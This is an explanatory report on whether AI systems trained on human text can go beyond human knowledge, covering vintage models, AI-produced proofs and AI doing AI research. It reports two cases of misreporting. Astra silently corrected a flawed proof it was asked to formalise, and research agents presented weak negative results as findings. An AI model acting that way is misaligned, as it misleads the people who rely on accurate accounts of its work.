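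In a 2019 laboratory experiment by Maxime Derex and colleagues, chains of five people adjusted the weights on a wheel to make it roll faster down a track. Each person saw the last settings the previous person had tried. The wheels got faster along the chain, but the participants' understanding of the physics did not improve.

Critics think such models leave out too much. Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in 2016 that the archaeological and ethnographic evidence doesn't support the predicted link between population size and tool complexity. Others give reasoning a larger role than copying. Modern physics does seem to need reasoning, since copying errors wouldn't produce the equations of general relativity. This supports the optimists, because an AI model may be able to learn reasoning from text. But people who reason well still have to find out whether they are right, so the loop still has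 a role.

Genewein and colleagues treat cultural evolution as a form of recursive self-improvement. Textbooks, tools and proofs save later thinkers effort, and AI systems could build up similar resources for their successors. Genewein and colleagues list the division of labour as a separate mechanism. Even with every relevant book, Einstein might not have derived general relativity if he had needed to spend his days farming or hunting.

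### Learning that changes the learner

Working on a problem for a year changes a physicist's brain, and the next year's ideas build on those changes. A language model's weights usually stay fixed after training, and it takes in anything new only through its context, the text it is currently processing. Steven Byrnes argues in *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that imitating people can't teach a model to keep learning as the physicist does.

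Suppose a network learned from records of the games AlphaZero played in its first 100 rounds of training, and then had to continue the record. To play as AlphaZero would in round 200, the network would have to work out everything AlphaZero would learn in between. The only known way to do that is to run the search and update the weights, round after round. A system that did this would be running AlphaZero's training loop rather than imitating its games.

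Developers can add such a loop to a language model. In the discussion under *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes accepts that this might work, but says the learning would then come from the code that gathers data and updates the weights, not from imitation. He also warns readers not to conclude from his argument that language models are dumb or can't possibly scale to superintelligence.

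Science offers a partial reply, because it keeps most of its long-term knowledge in writing. Each generation of scientists started from nothing and learned from texts and teachers, much as a new model learns from a corpus that includes its predecessors' work. The written record also shows how people became less confused about a subject over decades, and a model might learn to continue that process. But each generation of physicists also learned the latest results. The equivalent for AI is to train new models on what earlier models found, which is also a loop.

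### The abstraction barrier

Genewein and colleagues discuss the abstraction barrier, the hypothesis that systems trained on human concepts can't form new basic concepts from raw observation. They imagine a modern model trained on as many tokens as today, but from texts containing only the scientific knowledge available before Newton. They think it "highly improbable" that such a model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. If they are right, today's models do well on benchmarks because they have mastered existing human knowledge, and their fast progress on those benchmarks is little evidence of how fast they would move beyond that knowledge.

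The hypothesis comes from Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of the paper. His essay on consciousness, *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), argues that physical processes are continuous and don't come divided into symbols. On this view, an "active, experiencing cognitive agent" has to decide which physical states count as which symbols before there can be any computation. A critic's summary in *Computation enables action* calls this agent the mapmaker because its concepts give the symbols their meaning.

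Even if Lerchner is right about consciousness, the barrier also depends on the premise that only something with experiences can form a useful new concept. AlphaGo Zero is some evidence against that premise, since it learned to judge positions better than human players had with their inherited knowledge, although it explained none of what it had learned. Genewein and colleagues say that current models have no mechanism for discovering a concept such as force from scratch. Yet Internò and colleagues found traces of force in a network that had learned only from planets' positions, and these traces may be the beginnings of a concept.

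The pre-Newtonian thought experiment also needs a human comparison. A brilliant person locked in a library of books from 1680 wouldn't arrive at general relativity either. Humanity needed more than two centuries, thousands of people and many experiments to develop it. If a model failed, the reason might be that the texts contain too little information for anyone to derive the theory. To find a barrier that affects only machines, researchers would have to test a single step that people are known to have taken with the same information.

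Genewein and colleagues reply that groups of AI systems might still exceed human organisations, which is also their reply to the ceiling argument in general. They add that a shift towards interactive learning and reinforcement learning might remove the barrier.

A system that can form new concepts still has to test whether they describe the world. Genewein and colleagues call this the embodied bottleneck. AI may propose new laws of physics or mechanisms in biology at digital speed, but experiments are limited by how fast chemical reactions run and how fast machines can move heavy objects. They think this could hold the growth of intelligence to the pace of experimental science, which can be slow. Copernicus proposed in 1543 that the Earth moves around the Sun. If it does, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly over the year, but astronomers didn't have instruments good enough to measure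 the shift until 1838.

### Could a model from 1911 reach general relativity?

Demis Hassabis has proposed a smaller step as a test. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) reports that he asked whether a model trained on knowledge up to 1911 could independently discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same kind of test for known scientific breakthroughs in general. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, wants benchmarks to measure whether a model can challenge what it learned in training. In his view, science needs a "B student who sees and questions what everyone else missed" more than a student who can answer every question.

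By 1911 many of the ingredients were in print. They included special relativity, the mathematics of curved spaces, and Einstein's own idea from 1907 that someone in free fall doesn't feel gravity. A way to check the answer was available too. Mercury's orbit turns slowly around the Sun, and nineteenth-century astronomers had found that it turns about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory could explain. General relativity predicts an extra turn per orbit of

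Δφ = 6πGM / (c² · a · (1 − e²))

where G is the gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass, c is the speed of light, and a and e describe the size and shape of the orbit. For Mercury this comes to 0.10 arcseconds per orbit. The planet completes about 415 orbits in a century, so the total is 43 arcseconds. A system that knew only the texts of 1911 could therefore have tested a candidate theory without running any new experiment. In this case, at least, the embodied bottleneck would not have prevented a first check.

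The hard part is thinking of the theory. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) uses general relativity to argue that language models are "structurally incapable" of this. Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, distinguishes three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a rule to a case, induction finds a rule from many cases, and abduction proposes a new explanation. Einstein described this last step as a jump from experience to axioms. Zahavy thinks AI is already good at induction and is rapidly getting good at deduction. He argues that neither could have produced general relativity, because there was too little data for induction and a theory's starting assumptions can't be deduced.

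Language models can do some abduction, as The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might* explains. Zahavy accepts that they can pick the best explanation from known candidates, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease, and that a model could probably derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions. But he thinks a language model can't invent a cause that nobody has yet described in language. He proposes models that simulate the physical world as a remedy, although turning simulated events into axioms would still be hard.

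It is hard to say how much of Einstein's jump had no precedent in language. He put the idea about free fall into words years before he had the equations, and he took the geometry from mathematicians. His achievement may have been an unusual combination of existing ideas, followed by years of work to make them consistent. If so, better search and checking would help a model make similar jumps. General relativity alone can't settle this, because nobody can rerun history to find out how close other physicists were to making the same jump.

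The test would also need a fair way to choose the best theory. If a model wrote a million theories of gravity and a modern physicist picked the one that matched Einstein's, the physicist would have supplied a large part of the discovery. To pass without help, the model would have to choose its own best theory, for instance by checking each one against Mercury's orbit.

### Models that have read only old texts

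Several groups have trained "vintage" language models, which learn only from texts written before some date. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) describes an early one with 774 million parameters, trained on books from 1880 to 1914 for about $1,440. The model imitated the style of the period well, but its writing was less coherent than GPT-4o's.

Even small models trained on historical texts can produce conjectures. In *TimeCapsule*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on Victorian texts from 1800 to 1875. When they asked it about modern things absent from those texts, it explained them by analogy, calling a computer a "hypertrophied lung". Analogy is one of the methods people use to make discoveries, but the model had no way to test its analogies and discard the bad ones.

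Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, scaled their model to 7.24 billion parameters and 54 billion tokens. It shows reasonable language understanding, and its training data ends two years before general relativity. They also built a benchmark for it that covers 2,344 historical events.

The largest of these models, according to its developers, is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text written before 1931. Levine and colleagues tested whether it could write programs in Python, a language from 1991, after seeing a few examples. Given 100 attempts per problem, it solved some, but every correct solution was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the most interesting one, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and talkie wrote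 the function that decodes it. It only had to change a plus sign to a minus sign, but this suggests some grasp of what an inverse is. Vintage models did far worse than models trained on the web, which contains a lot of code, though they improved slowly and steadily with scale.

talkie's forecasts are weaker. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, it considers a second world war unlikely, while warning of "smouldering animosities" in Europe. It imagines 2026 as a world of railways and steamships that cross from London to New York in ten days. The fastest liners of 1929 already crossed the Atlantic in under five. The model answered more like an average of its older books than like a well-informed person of 1930, as one would expect from training that rewards typical text.

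The attempt closest to Hassabis's test is Michael Hla's GPT-1900, a model with 3.3 billion parameters trained on texts from before 1900. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a version trained further with reinforcement learning on observations that nineteenth-century physics can't explain, such as the photoelectric effect and radioactive decay. The model has to work out why the old theory fails. This version scored 0.58 on the project's physics evaluation, and a later one did better. But someone who knew modern physics had picked out the observations that mattered, while the physicists of 1900 had to recognise them among many puzzles, most of which did not overturn existing theory.

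These models are all too weak for us to learn much from their failures. *Chronologic* (2026) tests how well language models represent the past, and the conversational version of talkie scored 22.6 on its knowledge questions, compared with 98.2 for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. Poor scans are one cause of such weakness. In a controlled experiment, Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on conventional machine transcriptions of old texts had 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions with the same compute. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. They estimated that well over a trillion tokens of historical text are available, enough for a model at the level of the original ChatGPT, which is far below current systems.

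A success could be misleading too, because later knowledge leaks into the training data through misdated books and modern footnotes. For example, talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. The standard version of GPT-1900 was also trained on some data from after 1900, according to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, so the project trained a separate version without it. One leaked page of a physics textbook could spoil the result of a relativity test.

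*The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) tries to settle the matter with a formal argument instead. It defines a boundary based on the range of a model's training examples and the predictions learned from them, and states that the model's knowledge is "strictly confined" within it. The conclusion follows largely from the definition, which leaves open whether everything that can be worked out from the examples also counts as inside. The Python test also shows that the boundary moves easily, since a few examples in the prompt let talkie write working code in a language created sixty years after its texts end.

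### Contact with the world, memory and numbers

A model in pretraining inherits the results of far more measurements than any scientist could read, so it starts with much more information about the world than Kepler had. Unlike a scientist, though, it can't choose what to measure next, so it can't collect data on a question that nobody has asked yet. AI systems that run code or direct laboratory equipment can, and when they use the results to improve, they become part of a loop like the one that produced human science.

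Researchers disagree about how serious the lack of lasting memory is. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called it a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve, and that Ilya Sutskever agreed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was evidence that the problem is easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

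Notes are a partial substitute, since a model can write down what it has learned and read it again later. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that this will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027, but it also describes a failure in which the model Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up an irrelevant note because the note appeared at the start of its context. A scientist's notebook works because its owner also remembers, without looking anything up, which problems are worth working on. It is unclear whether written notes can replace that judgement.

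AI has a clear advantage in numbers. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel expects that within a decade or two there will be billions of human-like intelligences that can copy themselves and merge what they learn. Human scientists can't do this. A new physicist needs more than twenty years of education, and most of what they learn is lost when they die.

Henrich's model is a reason for some caution about how much numbers alone would achieve. The gain per generation grows only with the logarithm of the population, so a thousand times as many learners add just 6.9β. The formula also assumes that learners make independent errors, whereas copies of one model tend to make the same ones. A million copies might therefore explore fewer ideas than a much smaller group of people with different educations and convictions. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question whether identical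 language models can gain much from working together, and add that today's groups of AI agents benefit mainly from working in parallel, not from real specialisation.

Speed helps most when the work is thinking. A million fast copies of an AI might have worked through the consequences of general relativity within days of its publication in 1915. But they would still have needed a total solar eclipse and clear skies to measure how far the Sun bends starlight, and astronomers did not get convincing photographs until 1919.

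## New results produced by AI systems, and what produced them

Vintage models are too weak to show whether a machine can go beyond the human knowledge it was trained on. A current system faces a similar test when it attempts a problem nobody has solved, because no text contains an answer it could recall. Since 2023, AI systems have found answers to many such problems, most of them in mathematics, where a computer can check the results. Whether these results are evidence against a limit on what imitation can achieve depends on what else helped produce them, such as reinforcement learning, search, an automatic check or human direction.

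Old answers are also easily mistaken for new ones. SiliconANGLE (2026) recounts that in October 2025 an OpenAI vice president claimed GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had actually found published solutions that the website listing the problems had missed.

### Evolving programs

FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2023, was an early success. One of the problems it worked on generalises the card game Set. Each of the game's 81 cards has four features, such as colour, and each feature comes in three variants. Three cards form a set if every feature is either the same on all three or different on all three. At most 20 cards can be laid out without a set among them. Mathematicians call a collection that contains no set a cap set, and ask how large one can be when the cards have n features. With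 eight features there are 3⁸, or 6,561, cards, and the largest cap set found before FunSearch contained 496.

The researchers wrote a short program that goes through the cards in some order and keeps each one unless it would complete a set. They left out the function that decides the order, which a language model had to supply through a loop:

1. The system picks two of the functions found so far, favouring good ones, and shows them to the model with the worse one first.
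2. The model writes a third version.
3. The system runs the program with the new function. It discards the function if the program crashes or takes too long, and otherwise scores it by the size of the cap set.
4. The function goes into a database, where a high score makes it more likely to appear in later prompts.

The database holds several separate populations of functions, so that one early success doesn't crowd out everything else. From time to time the system empties the weaker half of these populations and restarts each one with the best function from a surviving population.

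FunSearch found a cap set of 512 cards using runs of about a million samples. The result is easy to check because any two cards determine the one card that would complete a set with them. A computer only has to confirm, for each of the 130,816 pairs, that this third card is not among the 512.

The loop improved the answer to one problem, but the model's weights did not change during the search, so the model was no better at the next problem. Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe the model mainly as a source of varied programs that occasionally contain an interesting idea. The scoring then selected the better programs.

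Because the output was a program and not just a list of cards, people could learn from it. In a related construction, the researchers noticed that the code treated certain groups of features symmetrically, and they found better solutions by restricting the search to those with that symmetry. The size of the largest cap set grows roughly as Cⁿ, and the work raised the proven lower bound for C from 2.2180 to 2.2202.

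AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in 2025, runs a similar loop with stronger models and rewrites whole programs instead of one short function. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64, and the previous best method that also extends to larger matrices, from 1969, takes 49. On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about three-quarters of cases and beat it in about a fifth. It did worse when the researchers switched off the evolution and gave the model the same starting program every time, so the gains did not come only from drawing many samples.

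Such loops need a score that can rise gradually. A cap set can be scored by its size, so one of 500 cards is better than one of 496, but there is no obvious way to score an incomplete proof.

### Sixty-eight open problems

A proof checker can confirm a complete proof, though it can't score a partial one. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses such a checker to test AI systems on 68 open Erdős conjectures. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, chose conjectures whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. Each AI system had one attempt per conjecture to write a proof or disproof in Lean, with no human help and a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

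GPT-6 Astra, in a version from before its release, solved two. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups, Astra solved three more:

| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: sets whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74: colouring graphs that are almost two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
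| 126: primes that divide sums of pairs | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548: trees inside graphs (Erdős–Sós conjecture) | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571: growth rates of graphs that avoid a pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts together cost over $220,000. Another 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures produced nothing. The scores may understate mathematical ability, because a system can find an argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that the written proof of an earlier result by an OpenAI model took 18 pages, while the Lean version took 1.2 million lines.

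Erdős posed Problem 1 in 1931. The problem is to find how small the largest number in a set of n whole numbers can be if no two subsets have the same sum. Powers of two work, as in {1, 2, 4, 8}, but {3, 5, 6, 7} also works and its largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that, for any fixed fraction, there is a set whose largest number is below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

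The proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture is short enough to outline. A graph is a collection of points, some of them joined by edges, and a tree is a connected graph without closed loops. The conjecture states that a graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree with k points, for any k up to n. Astra's proof goes through all n! orderings of the points. In each ordering it counts the positions whose point shares an edge with the first point. If the graph has m edges, the total is

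2m · (n − 1)!

By induction, this total is at most (k − 2) · n! if the graph lacks some tree with k points. Dividing both sides by 2 · (n − 1)! gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2. So a graph with more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree with k points. Mathematicians had worked on the conjecture since 1962 and had proved many special cases.

By 29 October 2026, AI systems or people had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release that month.

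### Ten thousand agents and a vortex

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million from the Clay Mathematics Institute, is to determine whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced in September that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which the official statement of the problem allows. The solution is a vortex that shrinks and stretches as it spins faster.

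About 10,000 agents, all running an unreleased model, found the proof in 88 hours. They wrote about 130 billion tokens, which would take a person several hundred years to read. Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean. OpenAI's staff steered the work but did not supply the mathematics. They assigned different versions of the problem to different groups of agents, moved agents over from other problems when this one looked promising, gave them the system's earlier result on a simpler equation, and passed useful findings between groups.

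The agents also built on a strategy from two human mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had shown how to combine infinitely many well-behaved flows into one that reaches infinite speed. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that the force in their construction was not smooth enough to meet the prize conditions, and that the AI systems appear to have removed that obstacle. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official problem statement, called the two mathematicians the heroes of the story.

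The Lean code and the written paper contain different arguments. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that one bound in the paper uses four extra derivatives, while the closest statement in the code needs five because it takes another route. They also gave Astra a proof with a wrong factorisation and asked for a Lean version. Astra returned a correct proof without reporting the change. A Lean check therefore shows that a theorem is true without showing that the accompanying explanation is right. Hansen believes that the Navier–Stokes code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

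The Clay institute said in September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that it would not rush its review. On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge claimed a stronger result in which no outside force acts on the fluid. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that nobody can fully check this result until the two release a file of numerical data.

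### From 722 manuscripts to the Riemann hypothesis

The October release consisted of 722 manuscripts. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a count of 377 results, most of them from a single prompt, so most of the batch involved little human direction. Many of the results have Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that those without one could contain errors. Later that month, OpenAI announced a proof concerning another Millennium problem, on the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics, but has withheld all 1,147 pages while a committee of physicists decides what to do with them.

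The year's most famous result, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, needed much more guidance. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how far the number of primes below a given value can differ from a standard estimate. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November after months of work with Claude. He chose the approach and steered towards a simpler version that he understood, and then, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me". Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reports that he admits he is not yet expert in the parts Claude worked out.

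The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisation that develops Lean and the initiative behind its mathematical library certified the proof a day later, after running several independent checkers. By early December the Clay institute had not decided whether to award the prize, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

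### A disputed enzyme

Outside mathematics, it can be harder to establish what an AI system contributed. Reuters reported in September 2026 that Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

If the group is right, the central idea could have reached the model through a conversation, without appearing in any training text. Claude might still have added something the group lacked. An outsider would need the full transcripts and dated laboratory records to establish who had the idea, because experiments can only establish what an enzyme does.

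There is a similar dispute over Navier–Stokes. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had drawn on drafts that he and Alpöge kept in its coding tool. OpenAI first said it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from their use had helped improve its models. It later said it had investigated internally and ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts.

### What the systems had in common

All of these systems began with a model trained on human text. The 2026 models had also gone through reinforcement learning, but their developers have not disclosed how much, or on which tasks.

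| Result | Reinforcement learning | Search | Check | Human direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch's cap set | None in the loop | About a million samples per run | Exact, by program | People wrote the scorer and most of the program |
| AlphaEvolve's matrix method | None in the loop | Evolution of whole programs | Exact, by program | People wrote the scorer and the first version |
| Astra's Erdős solutions | Before the test | Hours of attempts by an agent and its helpers | Lean | Choice of problems |
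| Navier–Stokes | Before the search; training also continued during it | About 10,000 agents | Lean | Steering between groups, but no proof steps |
| Riemann hypothesis | Before the project | Months of repeated attempts | Lean | An expert chose the approach |
| Enzyme system | Before the project | Undisclosed | Experiments | Disputed |

None of the mathematical results came from a model that just wrote down its most probable answer. They are strong evidence that imitation combined with search and a reliable check can go beyond what people know, but only weak evidence that imitation is enough by itself. FunSearch comes closest to isolating the role of imitation, because all the ideas came from a model that no one had trained on the problem. But it needed a scorer to find the few good ideas among a million.

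The Erdős test shows that better models also matter. All five models had the same tools, checker and budget, and only Astra succeeded. Luck probably doesn't explain this, since Astra solved problems 74 and 126 on every attempt. We can't tell whether the improvement came from pretraining or reinforcement learning.

### New ideas or faster recombination?

These results could mean that AI has begun to exceed human knowledge. No text contained the theorems, and some of the theorems contradicted what experts believed. Erdős expected the opposite answer to problem 1, so a model that repeated the prevailing opinion would have got it wrong. This counts against the claim that a system trained on text can produce only what people already know.

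On the other reading, the systems combine human concepts faster and more persistently than people can. The Navier–Stokes proof extends a human strategy. Torres cites a number theorist who says the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. When OpenAI announced ten results in August, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used recent ideas from the literature without proper citation. This reading is compatible with the abstraction barrier, since a system could prove many theorems without forming any new basic concepts.

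The two readings overlap, because a lot of good human mathematics is recombination too. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a small change to existing methods may solve even a famous problem, and that experts need time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one. The short proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture could be an original insight or a simple trick that everyone missed.

Recombination of human ideas is the better-supported explanation of these results for now, mainly because experts have traced so much of the work to its sources. But relying on recombination may not limit AI much if human concepts can still be combined in thousands of valuable new ways. Whether AI can do more than recombine will matter more once the easier combinations run out.

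The most convincing evidence for telling the readings apart would be a definition or method that originates with an AI system and that other researchers adopt for problems it wasn't designed to solve. There are early hints of this. The symmetry in FunSearch's code was useful to the researchers, though only within the same project. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that an AI disproof from May has already inspired further work. But when Bloom studied Astra's solution to problem 1, he found it more natural to restate it in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), so in that case a person supplied the more useful concept.

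The Erdős test measures only whether a system can answer questions that people have asked, but posing good questions would be evidence too. In much of mathematics, finding the right question is harder than answering it, and an AI conjecture that reorganised a field would be difficult to dismiss as the result of persistence.

Researchers could also test a model trained without the papers of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, the key human precursor to the Navier–Stokes result. If that model reached the result, the strategy in those papers would not explain its success. Training a frontier model for this purpose would be very expensive, and researchers would also have to exclude later papers that discuss the strategy.

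In March, before the Riemann proof appeared, the mathematician Terence Tao said that a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. If specialists find a new type of mathematics in the proof's 17 million lines, the case for novelty becomes much stronger. A new connection would be recombination, though of a kind that mathematicians value highly. Alpöge expects most of the argument to become unnecessary once somebody finds a simpler route.

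If AI systems can only recombine existing concepts, they should eventually reach problems that no amount of extra computation solves until people contribute new concepts. Astra's 172 failed attempts looked a little like such a limit, but within two months OpenAI's release had solved many more of the 68 problems.

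## AI systems doing AI research

A system that can only recombine human concepts might still help build a successor without that limit. Self-play, RLVR and self-generated data all improve a model through a learning algorithm that people designed. AlphaZero's training, for example, updated the network's weights but left the learning algorithm unchanged. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems can work on the learning algorithm itself.

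AI research done by AI systems could remove a limit that more data or more reinforcement learning would leave in place. If pretraining rewards a model for repeating people's errors, a new training objective could avoid rewarding them. If text is running out, a better method could let models learn more from each page. If imitation can't teach a model to keep learning, as Byrnes argues, researchers might find an algorithm that can. No method could supply the result of an experiment nobody has run, although a better one might need fewer experiments.

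### Code, data and division of labour

Genewein and colleagues distinguish three kinds of recursive improvement, each modelled on a kind of human evolution. "Genetic" improvement changes an AI system's code and design, including its network, training algorithm and chips. These determine how much the system can learn from a given amount of data and compute. This kind of improvement could matter far more for AI than it has for humans, because an AI system's design can be changed quickly and precisely, while people can't easily rewrite their own genes. Weak versions already exist, such as programs that search for better network designs and tune the settings of training runs.

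"Memetic" improvement comes from accumulating reusable data, as human culture does. One example is AlphaZero training its network to match the results of its own search. "Cooperative" improvement comes from division of labour. Specialists save resources, which the group uses to add members and specialise further.

Only genetic improvement changes the learning method directly. The other two kinds could speed up genetic improvement, for example if thousands of AI systems doing research shared a record of failed experiments and divided the remaining ideas among themselves.

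### Would human-level researchers be enough?

The people who built AlphaGo could not have beaten Lee Sedol at Go, but they built a system that did, because inventing a way to learn Go takes different skills from playing it. Similarly, AI systems no better at research than humans could in principle design a system that surpasses people. Imitation training would then only have to produce a competent AI researcher, and many fast copies of it could design the stronger system.

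One objection is that research gets harder as a field matures. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that sustaining Moore's law, the exponential improvement in computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. That is an increase of about 7% a year over four decades.

Genewein and colleagues reply that artificial researchers would be much easier to multiply. A laboratory could run about 20 times as many within hours by taking chips from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. They also estimate that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, it would grow 18-fold in about 15 months.

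But part of the tenfold growth comes from spending 2.5 times as much on hardware every year. If spending stayed flat, cheaper hardware (1.5 times a year) and better algorithms (3 times a year) would give growth of 4.5 times a year, and the wait would be nearly two years. Better algorithms also come from AI research, so that gain would shrink if the difficulty of the research grew faster than AI could speed it up.

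Researchers also need experiments. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and only 10% to final training runs. A million artificial researchers would compete for chips with their own experiments. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the overall gain when a fraction f of a project becomes s times faster:

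speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

If thinking and programming take half of a project's time and become 100 times faster, the whole project becomes only 1.98 times faster. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June 2026 that human review of code had already become its bottleneck.

The formula assumes that people keep working the same way. A laboratory with almost unlimited help might choose its experiments more carefully or learn more from small ones. Cunningham and colleagues report an inconclusive attempt to measure how well researchers can substitute for experimental compute.

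### Research with a score and research without one

Some parts of AI research can be checked automatically. A program can measure a model's training loss, speed or benchmark score, so an AI agent can try hundreds of changes and keep the best. Researchers also have to judge whether a question is worth a year's work, or whether a failing approach deserves another week, and no program can check those judgments.

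Eric Jang set up an automated research loop on his own Go program. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast's summary, language models were already fairly good at implementing and running experiments and at tuning settings, but they struggled to choose the next question and to escape dead ends. Go programs are easy to score by playing them against each other, but a match result only measures the last change and is little help in deciding what to investigate next.

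On scored research tasks, AI agents have beaten human experts, for example at speeding up the training of a small language model. But the gains don't always carry over. AI-devised weak-to-strong methods, for instance, worked well on a small model but made no clear difference to Claude Sonnet 4.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested the parts of research that have no score. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data in tables no longer resembles a model's training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credit to run experiments. An author of each original paper graded the agent's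 paper as a conference reviewer would.

Both reviewers rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, running hundreds of experiments and repairing machines that crashed. Their first ideas resembled those of the original authors, but they dropped these ideas after small, weak tests and presented the negative results as findings. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unused.

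The agents also asked other AI systems to review their drafts. The AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of trying a new approach. Kirgis and colleagues see a possible generation–verification gap, in which AI systems are better at judging research than producing it. If AI reviewers can recognise good research, developers could train better AI researchers by using the reviewers' judgments as a reward. But both papers were bad, so the test can't show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

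Two papers are a small sample, and the human reviewers knew that an AI system had written what they were grading. A different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways in a run on one of the questions. Stronger models have since appeared, and judgement may be improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite a test by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

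Good judgement may also matter less than the rejected papers suggest. Genewein and colleagues write that past gains in algorithmic efficiency came largely from many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. Agents that only improve scores could produce many such changes. Kirgis and colleagues accept that nobody outside the AI laboratories knows how much of the laboratories' progress depends on open-ended research. But developing a learning method that removes a ceiling is more likely to require open-ended research, because a new method may score worse than a well-tuned old one until someone has spent months working on it.

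### How much research AI already does

In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The figure comes from an automation index that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the "leads" level, the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

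The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic built an index of Claude's role in its internal AI research and development. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. One Claude system investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and another rated how automated they were. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. It did none of the measured work fully autonomously, but it at least collaborated on more than 90%.

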